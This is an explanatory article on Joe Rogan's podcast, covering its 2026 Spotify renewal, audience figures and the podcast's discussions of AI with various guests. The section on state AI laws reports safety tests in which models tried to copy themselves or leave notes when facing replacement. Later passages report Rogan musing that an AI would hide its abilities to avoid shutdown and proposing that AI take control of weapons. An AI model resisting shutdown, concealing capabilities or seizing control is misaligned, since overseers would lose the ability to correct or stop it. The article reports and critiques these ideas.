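On October 8, 2026, Spotify announced a third contract in a post headlined "Spotify and Joe Rogan Continue Longstanding Partnership". The company calls it a multi-year licensing agreement and says that new episodes will appear every week on Spotify "as well as across other platforms", which it does not name. Rijo (2026), in *Spotify renews Joe Rogan on multi-year license, price undisclosed*, found that the post leaves out most of the details that normally define such a deal, including the price, the end date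 and any information about advertising. The rest of the post is mostly compliments, along with a short questionnaire answered by Rogan.

No official value is known, although many headlines gave one. Reuters' *Spotify renews multiyear deal with podcaster Joe Rogan* (2026) describes the Journal's reporting most carefully. In its account, the new contract has similar terms to the previous one, which carried an estimated payout of $250 million. Other outlets applied that estimate to the new contract. Rosciglione (2026), in *Joe Rogan Gets Staggering Payday in New Podcast Deal*, describes Spotify as distributing the show "for a staggering $250 million", and The A.V. Club also gives that figure for the renewal. The figure may well be about right, but it is an estimate for the old contract, and Spotify disputed it at the time.

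Spotify will continue to sell the show's ads, according to The News International's *Spotify and Joe Rogan strike new deal with reported $250M earnout* (2026). The article says that the show's exclusivity ended in 2024 but also that it "remains in place", and both cannot be true of where people can listen. Rosciglione reports that Rogan and his team keep editorial control. The A.V. Club expects the contract to last through the 2028 presidential election, a guess based on the word "multi-year".

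Spotify has grown much larger since Rogan joined. It had 286 million monthly users in early 2020 and 777 million by mid-2026, 300 million of them paying, according to Cobb (2026) in *Spotify and Joe Rogan Continue Partnership With New Multiyear Deal*.

### Downloads

The oldest figures for the show's audience are monthly downloads. There were 11 million in January 2015, 16 million that October and, according to Rogan, 190 million in April 2019. A download is one request for an episode's audio file. Downloads outnumber listeners because an app that fetches every new episode automatically adds to the count even if its owner never presses play, and one fan who listens to twenty old episodes in a month adds twenty.

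Reporters have also used a figure of 11 million listeners per episode. In 2020, Podnews attributed it to Andrew Wilkinson, an investor, who had offered it as an estimate. By February 2022, Marquardt was reporting "more than 11 million daily listeners", changing episodes to days and not mentioning that the figure was an estimate. Wilkinson may have divided Rogan's 190 million monthly downloads by the number of new episodes each month. The show was releasing about four a week in 2019, or 17 a month, which gives a little over 11 million downloads per episode. If he calculated it this way, the estimate is too high, because it counts downloads of old episodes as downloads of new ones.

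### Followers, subscribers and plays

The show had 14.5 million followers on Spotify in early 2024, almost three times as many as the next most followed program, according to Sherwood News' *Are you experienced?*. By October 2026 it had 18 million. It also has about 21 million subscribers on YouTube. These totals reflect the many people the show has attracted over the years, but they include people who stopped listening without unfollowing or unsubscribing, so they don't measure the current audience.

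Plays and views are closer measures of actual use. Since June 2026 Spotify has defined a podcast play as at least 30 seconds of listening or watching, so a play may cover only a small part of a three-hour episode. Spotify did not release a play count for Rogan with the new contract. YouTube shows a view count for each video, such as 26 million in a day for the Trump interview, but these counts include repeat views and people who leave after five minutes.

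### Surveys and charts

Edison Research, a polling company, surveys Americans aged 13 and over who listen to podcasts every week and asks which shows they follow. It estimates that Rogan's show reached about 28.4 million Americans in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly one in twelve. This is probably the best available measure of the audience, though it relies on people remembering correctly what they heard, and it leaves out listeners abroad. In a 2019 Canadian survey, 10% of monthly podcast listeners said they listened to Rogan, more than three times the share for the show in second place.

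Rogan has topped Edison's list since the company began tracking in 2019. He stayed first throughout the exclusive years, even though his show had left Apple and YouTube. The show is also popular with women. In the third quarter of 2023, Edison ranked it second among American women and girls aged 13 and over.

Podcast charts rank shows without giving their audience size, and each platform's chart covers only its own service. On February 5, 2024, Rogan was first on Spotify, while *Call Her Daddy* led Apple Podcasts, where his full episodes had not yet returned. He topped both Apple's US chart and YouTube's podcast list for 2025. In an October 2026 post, Spotify called his show the top podcast "across all major platforms in 2025" without naming a source, but Rijo found that several public rankings support the claim.

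Spotify's year-end list has the same limits. Rogan led it every year from 2020 to 2023, but it covers only Spotify users. A lower place in any of these charts would not prove that his audience had shrunk, since a show can gain listeners and still fall if others gain more.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many different people listen to Rogan worldwide. Spotify's 18 million followers, YouTube's 21 million subscribers and Edison's 28.4 million listeners cannot simply be added together, because the same person may be counted in all three figures. The followers and subscribers also come from all over the world and have built up over many years, while Edison's estimate covers one country for three months.

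## How technology and AI became regular subjects

### Before ChatGPT

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, first came on the show on September 7, 2018, for episode 1169. He feared that unregulated AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to the notes The Singju Post published with its transcript. But the episode became famous because Musk sipped whiskey and smoked marijuana, the scene that opens Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018). Even a South African article about his warnings, TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018), uses a local word for cannabis in its title.

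Musk told Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and had warned Barack Obama in person. "This was futile," he said. "Nobody listened." He said AI could be terrible or great, and he was sure only that people would not control it. Rogan compared him to the movie character who warns everyone of disaster and gets ignored. Rogan also asked why intelligent machines would keep humans, a "dumb, finite form", alive, but got no answer, according to TimesLIVE.

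In February 2019, Rogan interviewed Andrew Yang about job losses from automation. Yang was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination and argued that automation had already destroyed millions of factory jobs and would soon replace truck drivers, store workers and call center staff. He proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month. In the month after the episode, his campaign received roughly 35 times as many donations a day as in the month before.

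This comparison cannot separate the interview's effect from that of other events in the same weeks. Two days after the episode came out, the Democratic National Committee announced that candidates could qualify for the first debates by attracting 65,000 donors, which gave Yang's supporters a reason to send even a dollar. He also went on other programs. Daily figures could show a jump within hours of the episode, which would be hard to explain any other way, but two monthly averages cannot. Rogan probably deserves a lot of the credit for an increase this large, but donations don't show how many listeners came to agree with Yang about automation.

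### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Soon afterwards Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcaster, appeared on episode 1934. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for #1934*, Rogan started by telling Fridman that ChatGPT scared him and demanding to know what "your AI people" had done. Fridman replied that the models behind ChatGPT had been advancing quickly for about four years.

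Rogan interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on episode 2044 in October 2023, and wondered whether the future of AI was a good thing. Altman expected it to be great overall but said it was "not going to be all a great thing", because some kinds of jobs and some parts of people's way of life would disappear. Rogan called this "a very honest answer", according to Transcript LOL's *OpenAI CEO on Artificial Intelligence Changing Society*, but added that AI now seemed inevitable. Altman agreed. He described farming, industry, computers and AI as one long technological revolution, and predicted that cheap intelligence and cheap energy would change life as much as modern medicine had. Rogan then asked what anyone could do for truck drivers and assembly-line workers, whom Yang had also worried about.

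Altman's answer covered only the milder risks. It left out extinction, although in May 2023 he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rogan later sounded less impressed with him. In July 2025, he recalled that Altman had seemed more like a politician than a regular guy, though still a "very nice guy", according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI's Sam Altman Comes Across Like He's Running for President*.

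By then Rogan was discussing AI even with guests who had no connection to it. In early 2025 the comedian Andrew Schulz asked him on episode 2285 whether AI concerned him. According to Sportskeeda, Rogan cited Musk's latest estimate, an 80% chance that AI would bring great advances and a 20% chance that it would be dangerous, and said that even 20% made him nervous. Nobody can measure such a probability, but Rogan's reasoning is sound, since a one-in-five risk is worth worrying about if the harm is severe enough.

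On episode 2325, Rogan and the quarterback Aaron Rodgers talked about AI's effect on work. According to EssentiallySports, Rogan was less afraid of killer robots than of people losing their purpose once machines do their jobs better. The two also discussed basic income. A monthly payment like Yang's would replace some of the lost wages without giving people something to do.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

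On June 3, 2025, Rogan released episode 2331 with Jesse Michels, who makes videos about UFOs. They discussed AI for about twelve minutes near the start, and Rogan was appalled that Congress might stop the states from regulating it for ten years. House Republicans had put this provision into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* calls it a ban on "any AI regulation at all", which overstates it, because Congress could still have passed federal rules. But Congress had passed very few, so in practice the ban would have removed much of the regulation that existed or was likely soon.

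According to Shortform's episode summary, *#2331*, Rogan gave two examples of why AI needed oversight. He said one AI had left notes for future versions of itself, and another had started uploading itself to other locations when told to shut down. A month later, he told another guest that "ChatGPT 4" had done both.

Rogan was almost certainly thinking of safety tests on other models. In late 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, gave several models a goal and let them discover that their developers planned to replace them. A few tried to copy what they took to be their own files to another server. The notes came from tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Rogan described the tests as if they were real escapes, but researchers had staged the situations and no model escaped. The results are still worrying because they suggest what a model might try given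 a real opportunity.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later. Before the vote, some Republicans were considering separate legislation in case the ban was removed, according to a report in The Hill that CSIS's *AI in the "Big Beautiful Bill" and Safety Concerns About Anthropic's Newest Model* mentions. In December 2025, Trump instead used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

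Rogan had sounded different a few months earlier. Soon after the 2024 election, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came on the show and attacked the Biden administration's approach to regulating AI, and Rogan seemed to agree. The two positions are compatible, since someone can dislike Biden's rules and still want states to be free to write their own. But Rogan does not seem to have connected them, even though investors like Andreessen were among those with the most to gain from the ban.

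### Yampolskiy on superintelligence

Two days after the Senate vote, Rogan released episode 2345 with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. According to Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*, Rogan "loves talking about artificial intelligence", whether with Musk, academics or UFC fighters. Yampolskiy discussed superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. When Rogan put Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of human extinction at 99.9%, Yampolskiy replied that this was another way of saying that nobody could control such a system indefinitely.

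Yampolskiy began his career keeping bots out of online casinos. He turned to AI safety in about 2012, expecting to help solve it, but every part of the problem he looked at seemed to contain more problems that he couldn't solve either. Speak's *#2345*, a machine-made transcript, has his argument in some detail. He starts with a point his critics accept, which is that nobody can guarantee software is completely secure. This is tolerable when the worst outcome is a stolen credit card, because the bank can issue a new one. But a superintelligence could kill everyone, he argues, so there would be no second attempt. The safeguards would have to work every time, and keep working as the system built successors more capable than itself.

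He illustrated this with the example of a system that makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in every billion wrong. It would make about ten mistakes in ten minutes. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of making none in that time is about 1 in 22,000.

Rogan asked how AI might destroy the human race. Yampolskiy mentioned hacking, nuclear war and synthetic biology, but thought these answers were uninteresting because something thousands of times smarter than him would find a method he couldn't predict. He compared people to squirrels, which couldn't work out how to control humans even if someone gave them more acorns.

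The arithmetic shows that mistakes are certain, but not that any of them would be fatal. Engineers design aircraft and power stations so that a disaster takes several failures at once, and they correct most faults long before that. Yampolskiy would answer that a superintelligence could prevent people from correcting it. That may be true, but then the danger comes from its ability to resist, and the error rate matters much less. Being unable to guarantee safety is also very different from facing a 99.9% chance of extinction. No one can guarantee that a particular flight will land safely, yet nearly all flights do. To support the 99.9% estimate, Yampolskiy needs to show that a superintelligence would probably want something incompatible with human survival and be able to get it.

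He also told Rogan that nobody had published a refutation of his work, then added that there had been "no engagement", so the lack of a refutation doesn't show that researchers accept his argument. He said that machine learning experts put the risk at 30% in surveys. The largest such survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, found a much lower median of 5% or 10%, depending on how it worded the question. Those are still alarming estimates for people to give about their own field.

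Rogan began by saying that people with money in AI tell him it will be good for humanity, but that he believes people like Yampolskiy instead when he hears them. When companies say they can control superintelligence, he said, "I feel like I'm being gaslit", and he doubted that they believed it themselves. He said that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities and slowly make people depend on him until they could no longer shut him off. Yampolskiy agreed with most of this but corrected him on sentience, explaining that safety researchers worry about what a system can do and that whether it is conscious is a separate matter.

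Rogan put one objection to Yampolskiy, which Andreessen and others had made, that his warnings were "fear mongering" about a worst case. Yampolskiy replied that computer scientists routinely plan for the worst case, as anyone designing a secure code has to. He also pointed to Nobel and Turing Award winners who share his concern. Rogan moved on to ask what the worst case was.

### Andreessen's optimistic case

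Andreessen returned in May 2026 for episode 2501. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI companies, so he is the sort of person Rogan was describing when he told Yampolskiy that people's opinions on AI follow their financial interests. Andreessen's financial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

Andreessen expects AI's long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive. His firm's summary of the episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), presents AI mainly as a way to add to people's abilities, with one person using good AI tools to do what used to take a team of experts. Andreessen said this was already happening in software, medicine and education. He also told Rogan that AI models now surpass human experts in areas such as medicine and law, according to Shortform's *#2501*.

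Andreessen describes tools that people direct and Yampolskiy describes systems that nobody directs, so they are largely talking about different things. If AI remains a tool that people direct, Andreessen may well be right that most people will gain from it. Evidence that AI now outperforms doctors supports his case about benefits, but Yampolskiy would also expect this on the way to superintelligence. Rogan and Andreessen also discussed mass unemployment, surveillance and China's progress, but the firm's short summary doesn't include Rogan's replies.

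### Rogan's own statements in 2026

Rogan has described AI in religious terms since at least April 2024, when he told Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, that it could become "God". Mind Matters' *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI* (2024) treats the idea with scorn. In June 2026 he told Bob Lazar, a returning guest, that people were making a digital god. Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan on AI* lists some of his reasons. He said that ChatGPT-5 "is essentially made by ChatGPT-4". This exaggerates a real trend, as AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI but people still direct it. He also said that AI chooses a nuclear response in simulated war games about 98% of the time. Such a figure depends heavily on the rules of the game and on whether it counts whole games or single decisions.

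He recommended a film to Lazar as well, the 1970 thriller about Colossus, a defense supercomputer that takes control of the world.

At about the same time, he also said that AI might govern better than people. In an episode with the comedian and political commentator Dave Smith, he used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look into allegations about the commerce secretary's former firm. The website Rude Vulture reported that he grew enthusiastic about letting AI run the government.

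He developed the idea in September with the Italian physicist Carlo Rovelli. He said his "crazy hope" was that people would eventually "farm off" government work to AI, including "how we interact with other countries". He asked Rovelli to imagine that all international conflicts ended the moment AI took charge of weapons and their use. He knew this would terrify people, but asked them to consider how badly humans had done. Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, also quotes him conceding that AI taking over the world would be "f***ing horrifying".

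Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that wants more human control over AI, rejected the proposal. "AI is a tool, not a governing authority," she told Fox News Digital. She said AI had no soul, no conscience and no accountability to the American people, and that humans must keep making the decisions about war and peace. Her strongest point is the one about accountability, because voters can remove a president who starts a foolish war but would need an equally reliable way to remove an AI.

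A more basic difficulty with Rogan's plan is that wars have at least two sides, so AI could end them all only if every government handed over its weapons, or if one AI became powerful enough to force them to. Rogan had told Yampolskiy that countries keep building AI because they fear what their enemies will do with it, which would make the first option very hard to arrange. The second happens in the film he recommended to Lazar, where Colossus ends war by threatening to launch nuclear missiles at anyone who disobeys. The war-game figure he gave Lazar also counts against the plan, if he believes it.

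Later in September he was gloomier. Speaking to the comedian Sam Morril, he compared AI to George Orwell's *1984* and *The Terminator*, both "on steroids", and to *The Matrix*. "I think we're in trouble," he said. He said people think the problem is manageable while AI is only breaking into websites, but asked what happens "when they take over the power grid?" He was presumably referring to websites that AI agents had broken into during tests and routine tasks. In *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*, an article for the tabloid site RadarOnline, West (2026) links the remark to Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in protest at the pace of development, but doesn't quote Rogan mentioning him.

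### How far his views follow the guest

Rogan tends to be agreeable with whichever guest he is talking to. He praised Altman's honesty to his face but later compared him to a politician. In 2024 he seemed happy with Andreessen's attack on regulation, but he later told Michels he was worried about a lack of it. Michels wanted expert panels to review major AI breakthroughs.

But he also voiced his worries to Schulz, Rodgers and Morril, two comedians and a football player who had no expertise in AI for him to defer to. He raised the idea of AI government with both Smith and Rovelli, neither of whom works in AI. Both the worry and the idea look like his own. His hope and fear both start from a belief he has expressed since at least 2023, that nobody can stop AI from coming. That leaves him to dread what it will do or hope that it will govern better than politicians, and he switches easily between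 the two.

It is harder to tell whether he has become more afraid over time, because news sites pick the most alarming or outlandish minute from a three-hour conversation, and they have had more reason to pick AI since 2023. A fair test would compare what Rogan says before and after the guest gives an opinion, in every episode where AI comes up, including the dull ones.

He clearly enjoys using AI. He has played AI-made songs on the show and raved about them, including soul versions of tracks by the rapper 50 Cent. Perplexity, the search tool he used with Smith, sponsors the podcast, and one of the company's founders was a guest in mid-2026. Rogan had told Yampolskiy that a financial interest in AI makes people call it safe, and the sponsorship now gives him a small one. It has not had that effect on him so far, since he told Morril "we're in trouble" a few months after the founder's visit.
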